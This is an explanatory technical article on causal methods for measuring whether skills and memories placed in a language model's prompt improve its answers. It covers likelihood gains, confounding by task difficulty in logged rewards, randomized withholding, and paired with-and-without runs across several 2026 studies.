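# Measuring whether guidance in the prompt helps a language model: likelihood gains with and without the text

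## What it means for a text in the prompt to help

A large language model is a neural network that takes a prompt, such as a question, and writes the text that follows. Developers often add guidance to the prompt, meaning any text intended to improve the answer, such as notes from earlier tasks, a procedure, or a hint. Guidance takes up space and can mislead the model, so developers need to know which items improve its work. The easiest thing to record is how often the model succeeds when an item is present, but that rate also depends on how easy the problems are. To separate the item's effect from the difficulty of the problems, developers need to know how the same model does on the same problems without the item.

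### A skill in front of a problem

A skill is a short reusable text that describes a procedure or an insight, usually drawn from earlier solutions. *ARISE* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trains small models on competition mathematics and has each model write skills by summarizing its own successful solutions. One skill, named "exponential_base_matching" and with the problem type "algebra", has the key insight that if the two sides of an equation are powers of the same base, their exponents must match. It also includes a three-step method and a final check, which is to put the answer back into the equation.

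To solve $9^{x+1} = 27^x$, a model can write both sides as powers of 3. This gives $3^{2x+2} = 3^{3x}$, so $2x + 2 = 3x$ and $x = 2$. Many models would find this method without a skill in the prompt, but a weaker one might try logarithms and make a mistake. The value of the skill therefore depends on the model and the problem as well as on the wording.

ARISE puts the label "SKILL:" and the skill document at the top of the user's message, above the mathematics question. Li and colleagues cap skills at 220 characters, although the example they print is somewhat longer. On one set of contest problems, the average prompt grew from 312 to 378 tokens, the units in which models process text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that prompting changes only the context and the activations the network computes from it, not the model's weights, which are the numbers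 set by training. If the skill helps, it does so by changing the probabilities of the text after it.

### Tokens and log-probability

A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each point in a text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, in which "all" has probability 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

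The probability of a longer text follows from these single steps by the chain rule, which multiplies them together:

$$P(w_1 \dots w_n) = P(w_1) \times P(w_2 \mid w_1) \times \dots \times P(w_n \mid w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

The bar means "given". If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, each given the tokens before it, the whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.1. When a solution follows a prompt, the entire prompt is to the right of the bar for every token, so a skill at the top can affect a line of algebra a thousand tokens later.

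Such products shrink quickly. In Li and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary response to a contest problem ran to about 2,850 tokens. Even if every token had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability near $10^{-130}$. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For the three-token answer, with natural logarithms, the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. Longer texts tend to have lower totals because they have more terms, so it is hard to compare two different solutions by their log-probabilities. Comparing the same solution under two prompts avoids this problem because the number of terms doesn't change.

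### Generating a solution and scoring a fixed one

A model can write by drawing a token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text, computing a new distribution and repeating until it draws a marker that ends the text. One attempt from start to finish is a rollout. Two rollouts from the same prompt can take different routes and end in different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.95, and in the limit of zero the model always picks the most likely token.

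Scoring uses the same network to evaluate a complete text that someone supplies, such as a correct solution to $9^{x+1} = 27^x$, instead of generating one. At each position, the network takes in the supplied text up to that point, and the experimenter records the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Even if the network assigns a higher probability to another token, the next step still uses the supplied text. Jurafsky and Martin describe this procedure, called teacher forcing, as part of ordinary training. A single reading of the text, or forward pass, gives the probability of every token in it.

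A rollout ends in an answer that a grader can mark right or wrong, and the result depends partly on sampling luck. Scoring a supplied text gives a number on a continuous scale with no sampling luck, but the number applies only to that text. A model may assign a tiny probability to one write-up and still reliably solve the problem with different wording.

Much of the work on skills for reasoning combines generation with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method suited to problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times (eight in ARISE), and the program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward, which in the basic scheme is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the weights so that the tokens of attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and those of the other attempts less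 probable. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, there is no contrast to learn from, so ARISE drops the group from the update. This training produces a log of rewards, which can also record the skill each attempt had in its prompt, so an experimenter can judge a skill by the rewards of the attempts that had it. It also produces full written solutions whose final answers the program has confirmed, which the experimenter needs for measuring likelihood gains.

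### What would the model have done without the text?

Suppose the model solves the equation with the skill in its prompt. To say that the skill helped is to say something about an attempt that did not take place, the one without it. Statisticians have a standard way of writing such claims down. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, presents it in simplified form and credits Rubin (1974), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, with first applying the ideas to the study of causation. Each unit $u$ has two potential responses: $Y_t(u)$, the response it would show under the treatment, and $Y_c(u)$, the response it would show under the control. The causal effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference,

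$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

For guidance, the unit is one model attempting one problem. The treatment is the prompt with the skill, the control is the same prompt without it, and the response is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some other condition, so a report of the effect needs to state the control too. A skill might do better than no skill but worse than a different skill.

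Nobody can observe the same unit's response both with and without a treatment. Holland named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the standard one. One can see a room with the light switch on and then off, but treating those observations as the two responses requires two assumptions. The room must look the same with the switch off whenever one checks (temporal stability), and the first trial must not affect the second (causal transience).

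An experimenter can give a language model a problem with the skill in the prompt, then give it the same problem without the skill in a fresh session. If the weights are frozen, they retain nothing from the first attempt. But the first attempt can affect the second if the model is being trained, because its weights change between attempts, or if it uses tools, because it may leave changed files behind.

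Guo, Sui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* that a model that solves a task with a skill in its prompt might have solved it anyway. Running the task without the skill helps, but a single attempt in each condition is not enough, because the attempt with the skill may succeed and the one without it fail through sampling luck alone. Guo and colleagues note that some variation remains even at temperature zero. By repeating both conditions, an experimenter can estimate the chance of success under each prompt.

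### Confounding by difficulty

Everyday logs seldom contain both conditions for the same problem. They do allow a comparison between the problems on which a system used a skill and the problems on which it did not. Holland calls the difference in average response between two such groups the prima facie causal effect. He shows how it relates to the true effect $T$ in the simple case where the treatment does the same for every unit:

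$$\text{prima facie effect} = T + (\text{average control response of treated units} - \text{average control response of untreated units})$$

For a skill, the control response is what the model achieves without the text, so the term in brackets compares baseline success rates, meaning the model's chances of solving the problems unaided. The skill has no influence on that term. If a skill has no effect but a system happens to use it on problems with a baseline of 80%, while the remaining problems have a baseline of 50%, the logged success rate will be 30 points higher with the skill than without it. If a skill adds 10 points but is used on hard problems with a baseline of 30%, while the model solves 60% of the other problems, the success rate with the skill is 40%, and the skill appears to lower the success rate by 20 points.

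Confounding by difficulty is the error of crediting guidance for successes that came from easy problems, or blaming it for failures caused by hard ones. Assigning skills to problems at random would remove this bias, because the problems with and without a given skill would then be equally hard on average. Working systems instead pick a skill because it seems to fit the problem, and the problems it fits can easily be simpler or harder than the rest. For example, "exponential_base_matching" will probably be assigned mostly to equations whose two sides share a base, and many of those are routine exercises.

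### Running utility, success gain and log-likelihood gain

A running utility is a score that a system keeps for each item of guidance and updates using the rewards from attempts that used the item. In ARISE, each new score is nine tenths of the old score plus one tenth of the new reward. The score takes little extra computation because the rewards are already available, but it doesn't include attempts made without the item.

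The success gain does have one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Skill Add Value?*, define it for a task $t$ and a skill $s$ as

$$\tau(t,s) = \mu_1(t,s) - \mu_0(t),$$

where $\mu_1$ is the chance of success with the skill and $\mu_0$ is the baseline success rate, for the same model working under the same conditions. The gain can be negative, and it can never exceed the room that the baseline leaves: a model that already solves a task 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points.

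In an example from Xu and colleagues, the model succeeds equally often on two tasks when given the skill. The last row of the table shows a running utility for these tasks, with a reward of 1 for each success.

| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill | 80% | 80% |
| Baseline success rate | 80% | 40% |
| Success gain | 0 points | 40 points |
| Level around which a running utility settles | 0.8 | 0.8 |

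The skill is useless on the first task but doubles the success rate on the second, and data from attempts with the skill could not reveal this difference, however much we collected. The gain can also vary between tasks on the same topic. Xu and colleagues imagine a calculator skill and two questions about the same medical quantity, one asking for a definition and the other for a unit conversion. The skill's procedure may help only with the conversion. The average gain over both questions would then not describe the gain on either one. Holland points out this limitation for average effects in general.

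Measuring a success gain takes repetition. A paired run is one attempt with the guidance and one without, under otherwise equal conditions, and its result can only be 1, 0 or −1. On the second task, if the two attempts are independent, a pair shows help with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, harm with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and no difference the rest of the time. So more than half of single pairs would fail to show the benefit of a skill that doubles the success rate. On the first task, where the skill does nothing, about one pair in six would show help and as many would show harm.

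The log-likelihood gain is computed by scoring a fixed solution instead of sampling new attempts. It is the log-probability of that solution with the guidance in the prompt, minus its log-probability without the guidance. Suppose the three-token answer from earlier is a known correct solution, and adding a skill to the prompt raises the probability of its last token from 0.25 to 0.5 while leaving the others unchanged. The answer's log-probability rises from −2.30 to −1.61, a gain of 0.69, which means the skill has doubled the answer's probability. Li and colleagues track an average of such differences over correct solutions and call it information gain. An easy problem does not produce a large gain merely by being easy, because its solution is already probable without the skill and the subtraction removes that baseline. The log-likelihood gain still only measures changes in the probability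 of particular written solutions, while the success gain concerns the chance of reaching a correct answer by any route, so one can change without a matching change in the other.

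## Evidence from logged outcomes: why guidance with high rewards may add nothing

ARISE uses the running utilities of its skills to decide which stay available. Under its rules, a skill that does nothing can rank near the top.

### How ARISE scores and keeps its skills

ARISE keeps up to 10 skills in a cache and up to 100 more in a reservoir, and the model can choose only from the cache. For each training problem, the model computes how probable each cached skill's text is as a continuation of the question. It usually picks the most probable skill but occasionally picks one at random. If no skill stands out clearly enough, it works unaided. In the training pipeline that Li and colleagues describe, the model makes one choice for all eight attempts at a problem, so the log contains no unaided attempts to compare with aided attempts at the same problem.

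After a warm-up period without skills, ARISE gives a wrong answer 0 points, a correct answer without a skill 1 point, and a correct answer with a skill 2 points. Li and colleagues say that giving the extra point only for correct answers keeps training from rewarding skill use that does not improve reasoning. But the extra point depends only on whether a skill was in use and the answer was right, so a model also gets it on problems it would have solved without the skill.

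The bonus does affect the system as a whole. When Li and colleagues went back to rewards of 0 and 1, the share of attempts with a skill fell from 73% to 31%, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest, fell from 56.4% to 54.7%. Giving the model random skills instead of matching ones lowered accuracy to 55.1%. So matching skills to the problem seems to matter, but we cannot tell from these comparisons which skills help.

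ARISE keeps a running utility for each skill and updates it after each use by $u \leftarrow 0.9\,u + 0.1\,R$, where $R$ is the new reward. With a skill in the prompt, $R$ is either 2 or 0, so the utility settles around twice the success rate of the attempts that used the skill. The last seven uses carry about half of the weight.

New skills enter the cache with a utility of 0. When the cache is over capacity, ARISE moves the skill with the lowest utility to the reservoir, where the model cannot use it. A reservoir skill can return only if its utility exceeds the lowest one in the cache. ARISE permanently deletes a reservoir skill only if it has never been used and its utility is in the bottom tenth, so a low score rarely leads to deletion. If the rules are taken literally, however, a new skill goes straight to the reservoir once all ten cached skills have positive utilities, and it cannot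 earn the rewards there that it would need to return.

### Two skills in the wrong order

In an invented example, skill A comes up on easy problems and has no effect, while skill B comes up on hard problems and helps a lot.

| | Skill A | Skill B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the skill | 90% | 40% |
| Baseline success rate | 90% | 10% |
| Success gain | 0 points | 30 points |
| Level around which ARISE's utility settles | 1.8 | 0.8 |

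If the cache has to drop one of the two skills, it will drop skill B, even though skill B quadruples the model's success rate on its problems. A harmful skill could also outrank skill B. For example, one that lowered success on the easy problems from 90% to 80% would settle around 1.6.

The mistake appears early. Starting from 0, skill A has an expected utility of 0.84 after six uses, already above skill B's long-run level. The scores still fluctuate with each new reward, but if the attempts are independent, the standard deviation is about 0.14 for skill A and 0.22 for skill B, so chance will rarely close a gap of 1.0. A plain average over all past rewards would fluctuate less as the log grew and approach 1.8 for skill A and 0.8 for skill B, so more data would only make us more certain of the wrong ranking.

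Li and colleagues write that skills with high utility but a low or negative likelihood gain were probably used on easy problems. However, ARISE computes that gain for monitoring and evicts skills based on utility alone.

### Baseline, contribution and bias

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoMeRL*, work out the general form of this error. They study agents that store records of earlier attempts as memories and keep a running utility for each one. Let $\mu_i$ be the expected reward of attempts that have memory $i$ in the prompt, which is what the log estimates. Now suppose an experimenter could put the memory in or leave it out at will, keeping the mix of tasks and the other memories the same. Call the expected rewards under these two conditions $v_i^1$ and $v_i^0$. The memory's marginal contribution is $\theta_i = v_i^1 - v_i^0$, and the attribution bias is $a_i = \mu_i - v_i^1$. It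 follows that

$$\mu_i = v_i^0 + \theta_i + a_i.$$

Only $\theta_i$ is due to the memory. The baseline $v_i^0$ is the reward the agent would get without it. The bias $a_i$ comes from the circumstances in which the agent retrieves the memory, including the difficulty of the tasks and the other memories in the prompt.

The split of the error between baseline and bias depends on which tasks we average over. The table applies the formula to skills A and B, with a reward of 1 for each success. For the second row, we assume that half the problems are easy, with a baseline of 90%, and half are hard, with a baseline of 10%. We also assume that skill A has no effect on either kind.

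| | Baseline | Contribution | Bias | Expected logged reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill A, over the easy problems it comes up on | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Skill A, over all problems | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Skill B, over the hard problems it comes up on | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

Yang and colleagues then ask how far the average logged reward $\hat Q_i$ is from the contribution after $n_i$ independent uses. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of a single reward, the expected squared error is

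$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q_i - \theta_i)^2\big] = (v_i^0 + a_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}.$$

More uses shrink only the second term. For skill A, the first term is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so the error is 0.819 after ten uses and 0.81009 after a thousand.

Yang and colleagues worry most about what they call the memory-reward trap. A memory is in the trap if its contribution is zero or negative ($\theta_i \le 0$) but its expected logged reward is above the baseline ($\mu_i > v_i^0$). Skill A is in the trap when we average over all problems, but not when we average over only the easy ones, because its logged reward then equals the baseline. Subtracting a truly matched baseline would therefore remove the error, but the log does not contain one. Without it, an agent that prefers memories with high scores will keep retrieving a trapped memory, and each success will help keep its score high.

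### Several memories, one reward

ARISE puts at most one skill in the prompt. Other systems retrieve several memories at once, which creates a second problem even when all tasks are equally hard. *MemRL* (2026) describes an agent that uses the reward from a task to update the score of every memory in its prompt. If a useless memory regularly appears next to a useful one, both scores rise. Zhu, Duan and colleagues call this free-riding in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

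Having the agent try its rarely used memories more often did not correct the scores when Yang and colleagues tested it on operating-system tasks. They started from a memory pool in which 10% of the entries were noise. Over ten rounds, the noisy entries in MemRL received 3.7 positive updates on average. Adding a bonus for exploring rarely used memories raised that average to 7.2, because the noisy entries had more chances to be present when the agent succeeded. The success rate in the last round fell slightly, from 79.2% to 78.4%.

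Yang and colleagues' own system limits how many scores can go wrong by keeping at most four memories for each task: the most efficient success, the first success after a failure, the failed attempt with the best score, and the latest failure. In the same test, noisy entries received 2.4 positive updates and the success rate reached 82.0%. The system still updates its scores from shared rewards, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show which memory caused a success.

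The usual way of retrieving memories makes the problem worse. Many agents take the $k$ memories that best match a query, with the same $k$ every time. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proved that a log of this kind cannot determine the value of any single memory, however long it grows. The simplest case assumes that the chance of success is a baseline plus the values of the retrieved memories. Suppose an agent always retrieves two out of four memories and succeeds 40% of the time with every pair. These three explanations fit equally well:

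| Baseline | Value of each memory | Predicted success with any two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

All of the memories help in the first two and do harm in the third. If the agent has tried every pair, the log still determines the differences between the memories' values, so we may learn that one memory is better than another without learning whether either helps. If two memories always appear together, we cannot learn which of them is better.

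Behnam found that no memory had a determined value in any of 55 configurations of fourteen memory benchmarks. The remedy is for the agent to vary how many memories it retrieves, share one store between questions and sometimes favor relevant memories that have rarely been used. On one large pool of questions, these changes raised the share of memories with a determined value from 0.1% to 79.7%, while accuracy fell by 2.6 points.

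Confounding by difficulty remains. Behnam's error bounds assume that, for every set of retrieved memories, the remaining variation in outcomes averages to zero. This assumption fails if some memories tend to be retrieved for easy questions. In ARISE, for example, the number of skills in the prompt varies between zero and one, but the attempts without a skill are at different problems, those for which no skill seemed to fit.

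### The case for a cheap score

Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, defends a score of this kind while conceding nearly all of the above. The score, Memory Worth, needs two counters per memory, one for successes and one for failures of the attempts that retrieved it:

$$\text{Memory Worth} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{successes} + \text{failures}}.$$

The counters can give more weight to memories that had more influence on the retrieval. Simsek proves that the score converges to the chance of success when the agent retrieves the memory, if that chance stays constant, the agent keeps retrieving the memory, and some other conditions hold. Simsek states that this is an association, not the memory's causal effect. *Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) includes the same caution about its own score, which estimates the average reward under the current retrieval method.

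Memory Worth may still be useful because it adds almost no overhead and can detect when memories become unreliable. In one experiment, Simsek stored twenty sentences, including facts about Czechoslovakia that gave correct answers for the first 100 episodes and wrong ones afterwards. The score for the Czechoslovakia facts started near 0.97, dropped below 0.40 around episode 300 and ended at 0.17. The other memories Simsek tracked ended with scores between 0.73 and 0.77. Scores fixed when the memories were stored would not have reflected the change.

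Simsek also ran simulations in which the true usefulness of each memory was known. They show how much depends on the way the agent retrieves:

- **Random retrieval.** The agent drew 8 of 100 memories at random, and its chance of success was their average usefulness plus some noise. After 10,000 episodes, the rank correlation between Memory Worth and true usefulness was 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.
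- **Retrieval tied to difficulty.** Thirty very useful specialist memories appeared only on hard tasks, which had a base success rate of 28%, against 78% for easy tasks. The correlation fell to −0.33, so the score tended to rank better memories lower. Counting only the hard tasks brought it up to 0.14.
- **Memories retrieved together.** A memory with a usefulness of 0.90 always appeared with one whose usefulness was 0.05. Both scores ended near 0.49. A clear difference emerged only when the useful memory appeared alone in about 30% of episodes.

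The first result supports the defence, but it relies on random retrieval, which removes the bias that real systems have. The second result repeats the example of skills A and B on a larger scale. Simsek knew which tasks were hard, but separating them from the easier ones still recovered only a weak ranking.

Simsek argues that favoring memories with high scores should improve results whether or not those memories cause success, because it moves retrieval toward combinations that have done well before. That may be true when a memory scores high because it was used with another, useful memory and the two are still retrieved together, but not when it scores high because the tasks were easy. Retrieving skill A for a hard problem does not make the problem easier. Memory Worth is therefore better suited to flagging a memory whose record suddenly worsens while the mix of tasks stays the same than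 to deciding which of two memories helps more.

### Subtracting an average

One fix is to compare each reward with the average for that kind of task. *Experience Makes Skillful* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in SkeMex, an agent for medical cases. SkeMex sorts cases into clinical categories, such as differential diagnosis and treatment planning, and keeps a moving average of the rewards in each. The credit for a skill starts from the reward minus the category's average. A language model also reads the record of the attempt to judge whether the agent used the skill, and unused skills get no credit.

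When Sun and colleagues removed the subtraction, scores fell by up to 7.00 points on one medical benchmark, the largest drop from any change they made to the scoring method. This is good evidence that raw rewards led SkeMex to choose worse skills, though it doesn't show how close the corrected rewards are to the true gains.

Subtracting the category average does not correct for differences in difficulty within a category. Suppose skills A and B belong to the same category and come up equally often, with a reward of 1 for each success. The category average is 0.65, so skill A scores +0.25 and skill B scores −0.25. The ranking is still wrong because the category mixes easy and hard problems. Finer categories reduce this error, but each average is then based on fewer cases.

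Now suppose that the two skills have separate categories, each with problems of equal difficulty. Skill A correctly scores 0. But skill B's score depends on how often the agent uses it, because the category average includes the attempts with the skill. If half the attempts use skill B, the average is 0.25 and the score is +0.15, half the true gain. If all of them do, the average is 0.40 and the score is 0. In general, when a share $f$ of the attempts uses the skill, the score is

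$$(1 - f) \times \text{success gain}.$$

A skill so helpful that the agent always uses it would appear worthless. SkeMex retrieves up to six skills for each case, so its category averages mostly describe an agent that already has guidance. These averages partly correct for case difficulty, but they don't estimate the baseline success rate.

### Comparing retrieved tasks with skipped ones

Holland's prima facie effect is also a common measure for agents that retrieve skills on their own, where the agent decides which tasks go into which group. Cho and Park (2026), in *Skill Following*, measured how misleading this comparison can be. They let 17 language models decide when to use a search tool on a small library of skills, nine for coding or eight for mathematics. Each search returned the full text of the three best matches. They also ran every task with the tool removed from the prompt.

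They computed two quantities from these runs. The retrieval lift is the accuracy on retrieved tasks minus the accuracy on skipped tasks, all with the tool available. The same-task effect is the accuracy with the tool minus the accuracy without it, on the retrieved tasks only. The two had opposite signs for 5, 6 and 3 of 13 models on three samples of MBPP+, a Python benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a retrieval lift of between 4.4 and 16.2 points across the three samples, while its same-task effect was a loss of between 15.6 and 22.2 points.

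Logged outcomes can also make helpful guidance look harmful. On a second coding benchmark, HumanEval+, the retrieval lift of Qwen3-235B was −7.0 points, but retrieval turned 13 failures into successes and 2 successes into failures, a net gain of 15.5 points over 71 tasks. An engineer looking only at the log might have removed a library that was helping.

It follows from the definitions that

$$\text{retrieval lift} = \text{same-task effect} + \text{selection gap} - \text{effect on skipped tasks}.$$

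The selection gap is the difference in accuracy between retrieved and skipped tasks when the tool is absent, so it measures how much easier the retrieved tasks were. Cho and Park found substantial gaps and attribute the reversals to them. But the last term can also contribute, since a model may do worse on a task simply because the tool is in its prompt.

On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 70B had a retrieval lift of +14.2 points but a same-task effect of −39.4. Cho and Park's counts imply that the retrieved problems were only about 10 points easier than the skipped ones. But accuracy on the skipped problems fell by about 44 points when the tool was available, and this drop is the main reason the lift was positive.

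The same-task comparison removes the differences in difficulty between the two groups, but Cho and Park point out that the run with the tool still determines which tasks count as retrieved. If a model tends to search when an attempt is already going wrong, the selected runs will include too many unlucky ones, and the skills will look worse than they are. The effect also covers the whole process of searching, reading and answering. In further tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2, the same-task effect was −5.0 and −10.2 points even when the search returned meaningless filler. With real skills it was −17.9 and −15.9, although the sets of tasks were not identical. So at least part of the loss may not come from the skills' content. And because a search returns three skills at once, a developer cannot tell from the result which one to remove.

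### Withholding skills at random

These repairs all work on logs in which the system chose the guidance by its own criteria. Zhu and colleagues instead change how the log is produced. Their system, TrackRL, also trains a model on several attempts at each task, but in each attempt it randomly decides, separately for each selected skill, whether to include that skill in the prompt. Some attempts at a task then have the skill and others do not, without any extra attempts. TrackRL also gives no bonus for using a skill.

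For each task, TrackRL subtracts the success rate of the attempts without the skill from the success rate of the attempts with it. Since both groups face the same task, the difficulty cancels out. The separate coin flips also break up the usual combinations of skills, so a useless skill no longer shares every success with a useful one. To combine the results from many tasks, TrackRL gives each difference the weight

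$$w = \frac{n^+ n^-}{n^+ + n^-},$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of attempts with and without the skill. Eight attempts split evenly have a weight of 2, while a split of seven to one has a weight of about 0.9. A single task gives only a rough estimate, so the system has to collect results over many training steps. The model is changing all the while, and TrackRL gradually discounts the older results for that reason.

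The attempts without the skill also show why a gain is small. The skill doesn't work if the model fails both with and without it, and is unnecessary if the model succeeds both times, perhaps because training has already taught the model the same method.

*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) offers some evidence that this kind of data is worth having. Its system deletes memories under controlled conditions to see what changes. On two benchmarks, credit based on these deletions worked better than credit based on observation alone, even though there were more observational records.

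## Evidence from paired runs: the same task with and without the text

TrackRL withholds skills from some of the attempts it already makes during training and compares them with the rest. Outside training, a developer can make a similar comparison by running each task with and without the guidance.

### Keeping everything else the same

A paired run isolates the effect of the guidance only if nothing else changes. Guo and colleagues keep the task, the model and its settings, the rest of the prompt, the environment and the grader the same, and add the skill's text to one of the two prompts. The model may still ignore the skill, so the result measures the effect of having the text available. If a run breaks off for technical reasons, they drop the pair, because counting a timeout as a wrong answer would make the skill look worse or better than it is.

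Repeating both conditions on one task reduces sampling noise only slowly. With ten attempts per condition, a gain from 40% to 80% still has a standard error of 20 points. Guo and colleagues instead run many tasks once in each condition. Lucky and unlucky runs then largely cancel out, so the average gain across tasks can be fairly reliable even though the result for any single task is not.

### A table with four cells

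The experiment covered 20 skills, ten for logic problems and ten for medical calculations, with 12 tasks for each skill. GPT-5.6 Terra attempted all 240 tasks once with the matching skill and once without it, at temperature zero.

| | Correct without the skill | Wrong without the skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct with the skill** | 204 | 23 |
| **Wrong with the skill** | 7 | 6 |

A log of the attempts with a skill would contain 204 + 23 = 227 successes on 240 tasks, a success-only score of 0.946. But the model solved 211 of the same tasks without a skill, including 204 of those 227, so the average success gain is 16/240, or 6.7 points.

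Guo and colleagues also compute a paired score. A task counts 1 if the model solved it only with the skill, 0 if it solved it only without the skill, and ½ if the two attempts had the same result. The average is

$$\frac{23 + \tfrac{1}{2}(204 + 6)}{240} = \frac{128}{240} = 0.533.$$

A score of ½ means that help and harm balance out, so 0.533 indicates a small benefit.

To see where the two scores part ways, let $\pi_{11}$ be the share of tasks on which both attempts succeed, $\pi_{10}$ the share on which only the attempt with the skill succeeds, $\pi_{01}$ the share on which only the other one does, and $\pi_{00}$ the share on which both fail. The success-only score $s$ and the paired score $\bar y$ are

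$$s = \pi_{11} + \pi_{10}, \qquad \bar y = \pi_{10} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{11} + \pi_{00}),$$

and subtracting one from the other leaves

$$s - \bar y = \tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_{11} - \pi_{00}).$$

In this experiment, the success-only score exceeds the paired score by ½ × (204 − 6)/240 = 0.413. This difference depends only on the tasks whose result the skill did not change (204 solved both times and 6 failed both times), so it reflects how easy the tasks were. If the tasks had been much harder and these two counts were reversed, the success-only score would have dropped to 29/240 = 0.121, while the paired score would still have been 0.533.

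We can judge whether the skills help or harm only from the 30 tasks where the two runs had different results. If help and harm were equally likely, and the tasks were independent, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 7 would occur about once in 200 experiments, so the benefit is probably real, though small.

Guo and colleagues then used the records to decide when to load a skill on 160 new tasks. For each new task, they found the most similar earlier tasks for the same skill and loaded the skill if their weighted score was above ½. This rule loaded the skill on 159 tasks when it used success-only scores and on 42 when it used paired scores.

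The model solved 146 tasks both when it loaded skills almost everywhere and when it loaded them selectively, compared with 131 without skills. Skills helped on 18 of the new tasks and hurt on 3, so loading them almost everywhere produced a net gain of 15. The selective version kept the benefit on 15 of those 18 tasks and avoided the harm on all 3, for the same net gain. It also used about a third fewer tokens per task, because a skill lengthens the prompt even when it doesn't change the answer.

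Harm was more common in a second experiment with 12 other skills and 240 new tasks, where the skills helped on 26 tasks and hurt performance on 20. On the medical calculations, always loading the skill reduced correct answers from 73 to 63 out of 80.

A single pair of runs can also give a false alarm. In another test, Guo and colleagues gave the model a plausible but unsuitable skill on 199 tasks, and 12 correct answers became wrong. They ran those 12 tasks twice more in each condition, and the harm persisted on only 6. They did not repeat the other 187 tasks, so some harmful cases may have gone unnoticed.

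### How often skills help and harm

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Skip?*, ran a similar comparison with multi-step agents, using one run with access to a library of skills and one without. The tasks came from BFCL, which tests multi-turn function calling; ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores; and Tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Benchmark and model | Pairs | Helped | Harmed | No clear effect | Helped minus harmed |
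|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, Qwen3-14B | 124 | 16.9% | 4.8% | 78.2% | +12.1 points |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 84 | 10.7% | 1.2% | 88.1% | +9.5 points |
| Tau-bench, Qwen3-14B | 181 | 18.8% | 11.0% | 70.2% | +7.7 points |
| BFCL, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 124 | 4.0% | 12.9% | 83.1% | −8.9 points |
| All pairs | 513 | 13.5% | 8.4% | 78.2% | +5.1 points |

The two BFCL rows show that skills for the same benchmark can help one model and harm another, so a developer who changes the model needs new paired runs. The large share of pairs without a clear effect is harder to interpret, because the agent chose whether to use a skill and may never have opened one in some of these runs. The figures measure the effect of having access to the library. Both the benefits and the harms of reading a skill could be larger.

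Relevance did not separate helpful skills from harmful ones. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each skill's description matched the task. On one measure of text similarity, the average was 0.721 when the skill helped and 0.719 when it harmed.

Even a relevant skill can make an agent fail at a task it could otherwise do. In one of the paper's examples, a user wanted to buy 100 Apple shares at $150 each. Without a skill, the agent placed the order correctly. With a skill for placing stock orders, it used the current price of $227.16 instead of the user's price, and the order failed because the account did not hold enough money. The agent then tried to cancel an old order that had already gone through.

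### Comparing single decisions

A long task contains many decisions, and the agent can recover from a bad one. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent called an unnecessary skill for heating an object and put down the tomato it was carrying. It still finished the task, but took 18 steps instead of about 6. The final result would not show that the skill had slowed the agent down.

An experimenter can instead start both runs from the same point partway through a task. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with an ALFWorld agent's stored memories. They restored the exact state of the simulation and had the agent choose its next action with and without one memory, keeping the other memories in the same order. An action scored +1 if it completed the task, −1 if it was impossible or repeated an earlier failure, and 0 otherwise. The memory's credit is the score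 with it minus the score without it.

Across 1,041 such comparisons from 45 tasks, the mean credit was 0.054, and 86.9% of the credits were exactly zero. The mean was 0.176 when the agent had just run into a failure and 0.029 otherwise, which makes sense because a record of what went wrong is most useful when the agent might try it again. Despite the positive mean, the text did harm in some comparisons. The nonzero credits average about 0.4, but each has an absolute value of at least 1, so at least about a fifth of them must be negative.

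The zeros do not prove that most memories are useless, for two reasons:

- **The score covers one step.** A memory that sends the agent to the right room earns nothing unless that move finishes the task, because a merely sensible action scores 0.
- **Memories can duplicate each other.** If two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one changes nothing, and both receive zero credit. Guo, Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem when they collect training data by also testing each memory alongside smaller sets of other memories.

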